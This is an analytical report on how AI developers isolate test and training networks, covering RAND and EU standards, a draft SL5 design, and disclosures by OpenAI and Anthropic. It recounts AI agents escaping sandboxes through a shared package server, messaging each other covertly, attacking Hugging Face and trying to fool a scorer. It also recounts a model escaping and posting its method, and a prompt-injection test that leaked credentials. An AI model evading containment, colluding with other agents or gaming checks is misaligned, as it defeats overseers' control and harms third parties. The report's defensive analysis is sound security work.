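RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, others ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that both sides could be right about different systems. A research server that returns short results can work under a tight limit, but a large public service can't unless the company splits it up, which weakens the protection.

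A developer could also say its security is "in line with SL4" without promising any of these measures, because RAND defines SL4 by the attackers a system can resist and describes its benchmarks as a guide that is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The phrase could mean that the developer has the SL4 measures, or that it believes it could stop SL4 attackers in its own way. An assessor can check the first claim, but the second depends on a judgement about which the experts disagreed deeply. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

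One quick check is to find out where a developer's models run. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet its SL4 storage requirements, though a more specialised one might. A developer that serves its models from ordinary shared cloud facilities would therefore have to explain how it meets those requirements. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges frontier companies' security to be broadly equivalent to SL3, so SL4 would be a considerable step up for most of them.

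A more formal standard may be coming. NIST (2026) scheduled two talks for a July workshop, one on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and one on a framework for an AI data centre security standard.

SL4 as a whole largely does not cover tests of a model's abilities. RAND studied only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. Its SL4 list mentions sandboxes once, in a recommendation to strictly control which applications may run in them. A sandbox that contains no weights could have unrestricted internet access without breaking RAND's rules for weight storage.

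### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, mentions sandboxes around models. Its safety and security chapter applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose what the EU calls systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The chapter binds only the companies that sign it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. The Act still requires companies that don't sign to give such models adequate cybersecurity, but they may show compliance in other ways.

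Signatories first have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. They then commit to several measures that affect networks:

- They prevent unauthorised access to the company network, with methods such as strong authentication and a separate guest network.
- They encrypt unreleased weights in storage and in transit.
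- They harden the interfaces to those weights against copying, for which a limit on output is one example.
- They reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, by using sandboxes such as virtual machines and isolated code execution.

Most of this resembles RAND's measures up to SL3. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so signing doesn't mean it uses any particular control.

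A developer could meet the code's sandbox clause and still run a test in which the model can reach other companies' systems. The clause is meant to stop a model from taking its own weights, and the techniques it gives as examples isolate a program from its host, not from the network. The code doesn't require sandboxes to block connections by default, or signatories to list the destinations a sandbox can contact.

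### The draft SL5 network

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, quoting NIST's controls and filling in the blanks or adding guidance for AI developers. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. The training programme MATS reports that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

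The draft mainly plans for a company close to automating its own AI research. The company would train models, run experiments and use its models internally on one "SL5 Network", with no connection to outside networks. The network may span several cities. At each site, all the network's equipment sits in a "Red Zone", a physically hardened area without wireless devices.

Such a network clearly has an air gap in the ordinary sense if it occupies one building and no data cable leaves it. When a company joins buildings in two cities, the cable between them crosses land the company doesn't control, and encryption becomes the barrier between the network and the outside. The draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row at each such connection, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. An attacker who taps the cable should see only scrambled data,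 but the cable is still a physical path to the network. "A private network with encrypted links and no internet connection" would therefore describe this arrangement more accurately than "air-gapped".

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say it is unresolved whether anyone can secure long-distance links against state attackers, even with several encryption devices in series.

The draft uses the term even more loosely for the Weight Enclaves, the inner zones that hold the most sensitive models, which it calls "air-gapped subnetworks". Each enclave exchanges data with the surrounding SL5 Network. Researchers outside the enclave can send requests to a model and receive answers through a connection with a hardware limit on outgoing data. The enclave is strongly segmented from the SL5 Network, but it is not air-gapped under CISA's definition, which allows no automated connection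 across an air gap.

Data entering such a network first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for hidden attacks, such as training data designed to plant a flaw in a model, and quarantine anything suspicious. People then review all or a sample of the quarantined data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available tools can't reliably detect a sophisticated attack. They also don't specify how approved data moves from the staging area to the internal systems. A person could carry it on a drive without breaking the air gap, but an automatic transfer from a staging area with an internet connection would break it.

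Code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before anyone installs it in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively inside. Answers leave the enclave through the limited connection. To save capacity, the company can send only a model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning. It can also have the strongest model, inside the enclave, plan an experiment that a weaker model outside carries out. Anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft leaves each company to work out the connection's limit from the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

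Under the draft, when a protected model writes and runs its own experiments, the code runs in sandboxes on the SL5 Network, outside the enclaves. A misconfigured sandbox might let the code reach other machines on the network, but not the internet, because the whole network is air-gapped.

### The case for and against air gaps

An air gap removes every direct remote route to a machine, so a stolen password or a secret software flaw is much less useful to a hacker abroad. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. An air gap also depends less on perfect settings, because a mistake in a firewall rule can't open a connection where there is no cable.

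The most obvious difficulty with an air gap is serving customers online. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. An air gap would have blocked any remote login. But Anthropic launched the model's limited release to outside organisations on the same day, and an air gap would also have prevented it from serving them online.

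Some customers could run a model on their own isolated network. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI from the user's side, citing concerns about privacy and control over data. This protects the customer's information, but the developer has to put a copy of the weights in someone else's building, where the developer's network isolation no longer protects it.

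RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes specialised SL5 facilities that only run trained models and exchange data through diodes, which let data pass in one direction. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but it now says that developers can build these centres with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, since their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer and Young likewise favour a purpose-built centre with fixed software and no networking, and they see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose one.

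Isolation also hampers research, because researchers change their software constantly and each new library must be screened. RAND expects an SL5 company not to let an engineer connect a laptop to fix an urgent fault, even when a critical service is down. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that lost computing time already complicates decisions about containing and recovering from a breach. The draft SL5 rules might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, or might require staff to carry updates between sites on drives every day.

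Those drives would also create a new way out. A two-terabyte drive that leaves once a day carries an average of 23 megabytes per second, about seven thousand times the rate RAND's SL4 example would allow over the network for a model of that size, so a thief would do better to target the courier than the network. Portable devices have defeated air gaps before. RAND cites reports that Stuxnet, the sabotage operation against Iran's nuclear programme, involved a mechanic who plugged in a USB device.

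Official guidance doesn't yet settle when an air gap is justified. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley quotes the draft as calling for "sometimes physical air-gapping". The stated reason in that passage is to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, not to prevent the theft of weights.

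The case for isolating a network is strongest when the network is used for training or internal use of models that a company has not released, because theft would do the most damage there and no customer needs a connection. It is weakest for public services, for which RAND looked to special hardware instead.

Test sandboxes are comparatively easy to isolate because they serve no customers, they usually hold no weights, and staff can load the software for many tests in advance. But they need a link to the model under test, which often runs on another machine. To air-gap the test, a developer has to put that machine inside the gap too. Otherwise, the sandbox is only as isolated as the link and the model server allow.

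## What system cards, risk reports and engineering posts add

Developers say little about test networks in their safety frameworks, and the standards they cite mostly concern model weights. To learn how a company isolates its tests, a reader has to look in its system cards, risk reports and engineering posts. The descriptions there are often only a word or two, such as "sandboxed" or "offline", and each covers only one test.

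### Several networks in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers the first model the company rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The network setup for its tests therefore matters more than it did for weaker models, and it varied widely across tests.

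The strictest wording is about ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 challenges in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To make cheating harder and leave fewer ways out of the sandbox, OpenAI used a version that prevents the model from installing packages and keeps the environment "offline throughout each run". The environment must still have some connection, because the model has to attack a remote target. "Offline" presumably means no internet access, which doesn't specify what else the model can reach.

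Those other connections matter even in an offline test. For a variant of ExploitGym, OpenAI planted two extra services in the test's supporting software that a well-behaved model should leave alone. It used the hardest problems and turned off its usual cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Some models are therefore likely to attack a storage server that they can reach from a sandbox.

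Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra. OpenAI says Irregular reported using "sandboxed environments without public internet access". The word "public" leaves open whether the sandboxes could reach a private network, and whether anything on that network had its own internet connection.

OpenAI gave Astra "web access" in the longest attacks it describes. The model could use up to 64 subagents to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, while experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. "Web access" could mean a search tool that returns text or an open connection to any site, and only an open connection would let the model attack a third party's server directly.

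| Wording in the Astra card | Which system | Permitted connections | What enforces the limit | How anyone checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Offline throughout each run" | ExploitGym | The target; no full list | The benchmark's settings | The benchmark is public, but OpenAI's own set-up is not | None given |
| "Without public internet access" | Irregular's tests | None listed | Not described | Irregular's own account | None given |
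| "Web access" | Expert-supervised attacks | The web, with no limits described | No network control described | Experts watched the runs | None given |
| "Strengthened network isolation" | "Higher-risk research workloads" | None listed | Unnamed "controls" | Continuous automated testing | None given |

OpenAI ran the test in one row offline, but not the test in another. Readers therefore need to check which test a claim about offline testing describes, especially when a developer summarises its whole programme in one sentence.

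The last row shows an improvement. While still developing Astra, OpenAI announced "isolated testing environments" and "restricted network and tool access", and paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new requirements. An outsider would find it very hard to show that either phrase was wrong, and OpenAI had also called the environment in the July incident "highly isolated".

OpenAI writes in the system card that its controls are designed so that a compromised workload or "supporting service" can't give unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. Including supporting services covers indirect connections, which "no direct internet access" does not. The passage still doesn't define "higher-risk", so a reader can't tell which tests get this protection.

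OpenAI also measured how well its models could defeat software of the kind that enforces such limits. Its Sandbox Bench has 22 targets based on programs like those in its internal systems, including three egress proxies. Astra defeated 10 targets, including one proxy. GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one target, which was not a proxy. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these programs alone, since it runs some of them inside containers and hardened virtual machines. Three proxies are a very small sample, but the result is a good reason to ask what other controls back up a proxy when a developer names one as its network control.

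For newer models, the system card's chapter on internal deployment is a sensible place to start. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has one, separate from the chapter on safeguards.

### Network limits that Anthropic's models got past

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The blog post *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich* recounts its best-known test, in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape a secured sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. The system was meant to reach only a few predetermined services, but the model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

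This account answers some of the five questions better than most. It identifies the system and gives the rough size of the allowlist, and the blogger adds that the sandbox was separate from the system hosting the weights. But a reader who knew all this before the test and assumed the limit would hold would still have been wrong.

Anthropic also measured how often network limits failed during training. According to *Section 4a*, a set of online notes on the same card, Mythos Preview got round network restrictions to find shortcuts on the internet. It tried in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. These rates are more informative than the word "restricted" because they measure what the model did, and readers can compare them with the next model's.

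A sandbox can also fail in ways unrelated to the network. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### Network controls in the risk reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten notable controls that protect model weights, three of which are network controls. The May 2025 activation report already included two of these, the bandwidth limit and segmentation. The third rejects operations on sensitive resources unless the request comes from an approved network location, so someone who steals an employee's credentials can't use them from a computer elsewhere.

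The bandwidth limit now appears in a risk report, so it is covered by Anthropic's promise about the safeguards described there. Anthropic still doesn't say what the rate is, but it describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the two-terabyte model in the earlier calculations was a reasonable size.

The February report also gives more reason to ask where the limit applies. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Copies of the weights are presumably on several companies' servers, and it is unclear whether the "sensitive environments" where the limit applies include all of them.

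Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report again lists ten controls, including the same three for networks. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. The caveats surely aren't distributed at random, but if they were, the chance that none applied to the three network controls would be one in thirty. A reader has no good reason to assume that the bandwidth limit applies without qualification.

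The risk reports also cover the coding agents that Anthropic's staff use, versions of Claude that write and run programs with some independence. In February, Anthropic wrote that "some but not all" of the more autonomous agents ran in sandboxes, a franker disclosure than most. The safeguards for the most common agents included sandboxes that could reach a list of permitted websites and some internal tools. Anthropic doesn't name those tools, any of which might have its own route to the internet.

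By the end of August, Anthropic had described using "sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers" for the most autonomous forms of internal use. The "or" means that an agent may have only a classifier, and so no network boundary at all. A sandbox can block a connection whatever the model tries to do, while a classifier is another model that assesses whether an action looks acceptable. Anthropic estimates that the auto mode in its coding product catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen.

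### "Block all outbound traffic by default"

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had set its computing clusters to "block all outbound traffic by default". The change was one result of a company-wide security effort that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It is a stronger network rule than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the announcement covers it in a single line of a list and leaves most of the five questions unanswered.

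The main omission is that Anthropic did not list the exceptions to its default block on outbound traffic, or explain who approves them and when they expire. A working cluster usually needs a few, for example to fetch software or send logs to the security team. But a cluster that blocks all outbound traffic by default might have a single exception for an internal package server, or two hundred, including public file-sharing sites.

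The scope is uncertain too. "Our computing clusters" might include every machine that Anthropic rents from cloud companies or only the clusters it manages itself. "Outbound" might mean traffic to the internet or traffic to anything outside the cluster, including Anthropic's other networks. The second would be much stricter because it would also block routes to shared internal services that have their own internet access. Anthropic says it retired some shared internal services in the same effort, which should have removed some indirect routes, but it doesn't connect the two measures.

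Firewalls commonly distinguish between connections a machine opens and its replies on connections opened by others. A server that answers customers' requests can therefore fully comply with a rule against opening outbound connections while sending out terabytes of replies. If Anthropic's rule works this way, it would stop a model's code from contacting an outside server, but a thief might still hide stolen weights in replies. The bandwidth limit addresses that danger.

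Anthropic did not describe what enforces the outbound rule or how the company tests it. It did run automated monitors over records of recent internal tests of unreleased models, and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources. It also found "various sandboxing misconfigurations" that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. These results are useful evidence about those tests, but they don't establish that every cluster enforces the outbound rule.

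In the same post, Anthropic also writes that its training and evaluation workloads "have typically run in sandboxes isolated from our production systems". Anthropic doesn't claim here that the sandboxes are isolated from the internet, and "typically" allows for exceptions.

The rule would not have prevented the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, because they happened in an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic acknowledges that its security effort had left out evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and has since asked outside evaluators to follow separate rules.

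The blog post's list of the ten controls in the August risk report does not include default deny, although Anthropic wrote two weeks later that most of its hardening work predated the July incidents. Default deny may well have been in force already, since the list covers only notable protections for weights. If Anthropic describes default deny in its next risk report, its promise to track and report noteworthy changes will apply to that rule too.

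### Three designs for customer products

Anthropic is much more specific about the products it sells. In its May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic explains how it contains Claude in three of them, with a different design for each kind of user.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a container on the company's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that adds a barrier between a program and its host's kernel. The container's files last for one session, and the code can't touch the user's computer. This greatly limits what can go wrong for the user, so Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own systems and keeping customers apart from one another. Anthropic says of the network only that the container runs on "isolated infrastructure", which is no more precise than the wording in a system card.

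Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on the developer's own machine, at first asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's security features. The sandbox lets Claude read files and change those in the project folder, but denies network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%.

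Because this sandbox allows Claude to read files, keeping private data on the machine depends largely on the network rule. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent login credentials to an outside address 24 times. The instruction appeared to come from the user, so there was little basis for refusing it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, such as egress controls and restrictions on which files Claude can read, would have prevented this.

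Anthropic documents an exception to the sandbox. A process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. A tired user or a manipulative prompt can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox.

Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge technical commands. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's approval, so it runs Claude's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two of the original design's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would keep working even if Claude's code took full control inside the machine.

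Anthropic later moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. It moved the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, because the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved the local connectors, which link Claude to other software on the computer and now run like any other program the user has installed. The virtual machine still limits the files and network that Claude's code can use, but it no longer contains the connectors, so the “runs in a virtual machine” description covers only part of the product.

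Customers also noticed that isolation prevented their security software from inspecting the virtual machine, so their security teams could not monitor it live. For now, Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards.

### Permitting a destination permits what it can do

Anthropic drew its "capability grant" lesson from the flaw that let files leave Cowork through a permitted address, but the lesson applies equally to test sandboxes. Suppose a team lets a sandbox contact a code-hosting site so that a test can download one library. The same site may let account holders upload files, post public comments and start automated jobs on its servers. In that case, the team's one new list entry permits all of these activities as well as the download. The automated jobs are the most troublesome because they may be able to contact addresses that the sandbox can't. A reader who sees only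 the site's name wouldn't know about any of this.

A better rule covers the type of request as well as the address. Anthropic fixed Cowork with a proxy that accepts a virtual machine's requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry a token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender, which closes an indirect route.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because a request's origin can be identified only there. Once it reaches Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as any other customer's. The choice is reasonable, but code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass a check that runs there, so the check is probably less robust than the two mechanisms outside.

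Anthropic also concludes from the same failure that the parts a company builds itself are often the weakest. Its virtual machine software and gVisor have been dependable, while its custom allowlist proxy failed. This fits OpenAI's finding that Astra could defeat one of three egress proxies. A developer that relies on its own proxy should be able to say who has tried to break it.

### Why products get fuller descriptions

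Putting the five questions to Anthropic's research systems and to two of its products makes the difference clear.

| System | Permitted connections | What enforces the limit | How anyone checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments that hold weights | None listed | Limits on transfer rates, no figures given | Central monitoring | Anthropic redacted caveats on six of ten controls |
| Internal coding agents, February | Some websites and internal tools, not named | Sandboxes, for some agents | Monitors on a sample of actions | Other agents had no sandbox |
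| Computing clusters, August | None listed | Not described | Not described | Implied by "default", but not listed |
| Claude Code | No network access by default | Named features of macOS and Linux | Anyone can read the sandbox's published code | A process outside can run a command without the sandbox |
| Cowork | An allowlist that includes Anthropic's programming interface | A virtual machine and proxies | Event logs for administrators | Local connectors run outside the virtual machine |

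The pattern holds for these two products, but developers describe some other products less well. The phrase "isolated infrastructure", used for claude.ai, is as vague as any description of the research clusters. In September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own "cloud computer and browser". OpenAI tested them with 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, none of which succeeded. This is good evidence that the model resists manipulation by email, but customers can't learn from it which network addresses the cloud computer can contact.

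Where the systems run probably explains much of the difference. Claude Code and Cowork run on customers' machines, where an engineer can watch the traffic, so Anthropic would gain little by keeping the design secret. Customers also ask questions before they buy. Companies' security teams asked why their software couldn't see inside Cowork. Outside researchers also report flaws in the products, including the one in Cowork's allowlist, which gives Anthropic something specific to explain. Hardly anyone outside the company can examine a research cluster in the same way.

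The need for secrecy is a better reason for developers to say little about the servers that hold model weights. A list of permitted connections would help a thief plan an attack. Anthropic says it redacts parts of its risk reports for public safety, and OpenAI omits details that might help attackers from its public summary of safeguards. But a developer could publish the number of exceptions to a default-deny rule without revealing which connections they allow.

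The argument is weaker still for test sandboxes that hold no weights. Their networks change often, and Anthropic described the safeguards on its coding agents as "evolving rapidly", so a detailed description could soon be out of date. A developer can address this by dating the description. METR already publishes the network rules for its own test sandboxes.

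## How to trace indirect connections, with OpenAI's test environment as the example

A sandbox with "no direct internet access" may still reach the internet through another system. To find out, an assessor can trace its connections:

1. List every system the sandbox can contact.
2. For each of those, list every system it can contact in turn.
3. Do the same for each new system, and stop when a round adds none.
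4. Mark every chain that ends at the internet. A single one means that the sandbox has indirect internet access.

Each system needs checking only once, so the process ends even if some systems connect to each other in a circle.

The easiest mistake is to record a service's purpose instead of what it can contact. A package server may exist only to download software libraries, but if the network lets it open any website, its entry should be "the internet", because anyone who takes control of the server can use all of that access.

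Small supporting services are also easy to miss. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that blocking outbound internet traffic does not necessarily block every route out. Its example is ChatGPT's code sandbox. The security company Check Point found that the sandbox blocked ordinary web requests but still allowed domain name lookups, which could carry a user's data out. OpenAI fixed this in February 2026, and there was no evidence of real attacks. A trace should therefore include the systems that handle name lookups, logs and monitoring data.

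The list should also record any place where one sandbox can leave data for another to read, because those sandboxes aren't isolated from each other. It should note which systems can change network rules, since they can create new routes after the assessor makes the list.

### Tracing OpenAI's research environment

Before July 2026, OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container. The main entry in the first round of a trace is a package server running JFrog's Artifactory software. Some workloads could also get internet content, under central controls, from a web cache. In ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the July incident, the model also had a target to attack in another container.

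The second round reaches the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the package server had its own internet access "for the limited purpose of downloading and installing packages". The web cache could also contact outside sites. OpenAI's environment, as the company describes it, had only one machine between the sandbox and the internet on each of these paths, compared with three in the five-part test network described earlier.

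The package server also connected sandboxes to each other indirectly. Many workloads used the same login details for it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, adds that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate. Models in different sandboxes could see which packages the others were installing.

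Further rounds of tracing lead deeper into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents got from the package server into a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. They gained enough control to create new public entry points to part of the environment, so a trace from the day before would have been out of date.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI described this environment three times in five weeks, with more detail each time.

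| Subject | 21 July post | 28 July update | 26 August report and post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall isolation | "A highly isolated environment" | No "direct Internet access" | Isolated containers, with rules that varied by workload |
| Package server | Internal third-party software, used as a proxy and cache | Named as Artifactory | Had its own internet access |
| Web cache | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Available to some workloads |
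| Login details for the package server | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Shared by many workloads |
| Contact between sandboxes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Unintended, but possible through the package server |

OpenAI described the environment as "highly isolated" and, in the same sentence, wrote that models could install packages through a proxy for package registries, the public sites that supply software. Such a proxy must have some way to reach those sites, so a careful reader could have found the main route on the first day.

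The missing web cache is harder to judge because the ExploitGym runs may not have had it. The July post described OpenAI's benchmarks, while the August report also covered training. The word "cache" would still have misled readers, because it suggests a store of saved pages. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used OpenAI's cache to create repositories on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anyone who finds a "cache" or "mirror" in a trace should ask whether it contacts live sites and whether it can send data as well as fetch it.

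People also tend to leave out exceptions when they repeat someone else's claim. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls the incident a major security failure. But it says the sandbox denied the models access to the internet and doesn't mention the package server.

### From the first relay to the alert

| Date in 2026 | Event |
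|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents first use the server as a relay to outside sites; around then, an internal team notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents knocks the server offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online |
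| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach an outside site through the server again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The models reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package server they had permission to use. OpenAI's summary post lists the rebuild under 8 July, but the log in its technical report gives 6 July, a date that fits the other events better.

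The first agents to try this, in May, were working on tasks outside cybersecurity testing. One had a spreadsheet task with links to online files, and another needed a protein database. The network blocked access to the files and the database, so the agents turned to the package server, one of the few tools they had. Comparing what each task needed with what its sandbox could contact would have shown that OpenAI had unintentionally set impossible tasks.

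By July, the agents were working together. METR counted about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR found that they could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool a scorer that they expected to check their working, though OpenAI's version didn't.

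The rebuild on 6 July shows why a trace is more useful than a test of one known route. OpenAI removed the shared login details, blocked the parts of the server with known flaws and restricted the requests that agents could make. It reported no change to the server's own internet access. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed that day, so an inspector who repeated them would have concluded that the route was closed. About 35 hours later, agents reached outside addresses another way. A trace would have found the same route to the internet before and after the rebuild.

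On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package server.

The open connection was therefore the one from the package server to the internet, and there was no effective limit on which sites the server could reach. The first site that agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker for an open-source project, which a server that only downloads packages has no obvious need to contact. A separate firewall that let the package server reach only approved package sites should have blocked that contact, even with a flaw in the server.

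### Was the environment "highly isolated"?

OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It disclosed the exception in its first post, and the agents needed a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Outsiders can confirm part of this. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that JFrog's release notes for Artifactory list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. OpenAI also says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

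OpenAI's design, a package proxy with an allowlist, was also a common pattern, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. ExploitGym's creators had allowed connections to public package sites, along with the tools for building one of the programs under attack. OpenAI was stricter in one respect, because it sent package requests through an internal server.

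Critics think the common pattern is the problem. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试AI攻入外部网站，真正的问题出在哪？* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, gives the views of several security specialists. Dan Guido, founder of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the incident a containment failure with the safeguards switched off. Jake Williams said that some people would call it a badly built sandbox rather than an escape. Another researcher argued that a true sandbox would have been physically separate from the internet. Daniel Card said that OpenAI had given the sandbox, or part of it, an unfiltered path to the internet. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that there was no filter, but any filter on the server's destinations clearly failed.

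Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the incident on a shared component with network access that every agent could reach. Browser makers assume that someone will eventually break their sandbox, so they build further defences to limit the damage. Horatau argues that OpenAI should have done the same for a model trained to find and exploit flaws. Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), doubts that the escape required a frontier model and thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have done it with the right software around it.

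These criticisms came after the event, when the weak point was obvious, but at least one person at OpenAI had seen part of the danger beforehand. The Stack reported that on 1 July Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, publicly warned that an overzealous model might try to take control of the system it runs on. He was describing an escape to the host, not an indirect route through a permitted service.

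The earlier signs are more damaging to OpenAI's case. Staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May, six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, and they let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not see the significance of the messages. That explains its slow reaction, but "previously unknown flaw" was by then a much weaker defence, because agents had already used the package server as a way out, even though the exact flaw they used in July was new.

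The defence also doesn't cover the contact between sandboxes. OpenAI acknowledges that agents used login details it had given them to set up their original message board, "without exploiting a vulnerability". According to METR, after the rebuild they could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI meant the sandboxes to be isolated from one another, but its configuration let agents communicate between them.

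The critics are right about OpenAI's wording. OpenAI was open about the package server, but the flaw explains only how agents used the route. The route existed because OpenAI had connected this shared server to both the sandboxes and the internet. "No direct internet access, but packages come through a shared server that is online" would have been as short as OpenAI's description and much more informative.

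### The revised commitments

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and initially blocked all outbound access from workloads in the container environment. It later removed Artifactory from that environment, which removed the route through it.

Longer-term rules followed in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced controls under which breaking into one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. This is weaker than it sounds, because the July agents combined several flaws. OpenAI went further in its technical report on 26 August, which contains three main network commitments:

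- High-risk or untrusted workloads get no "direct or transitive" internet access.
- Two separate layers of network controls enforce the limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.
- As the stated exception, these workloads may use a cached internet service that specific tasks need.

The word "transitive" is the biggest improvement, because it rules out the kind of route the agents used in July. The second layer helps if someone defeats the first or staff misconfigure it. It doesn't help with a destination that both layers permit, and both presumably have to permit the cached service.

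That service needs the same scrutiny as the old package server. OpenAI writes that other research workloads may use it case by case, "including for live fetching". If the service runs on the same machines for those workloads and the high-risk ones, a high-risk sandbox can contact a system that has its own internet connection. The trace then reaches the internet in two steps again, even though the service is supposed to give that sandbox only stored pages. There is no such route if the high-risk workloads have their own copy of the service with no outside connection and staff load the pages separately. OpenAI hasn't explained which arrangement it uses.

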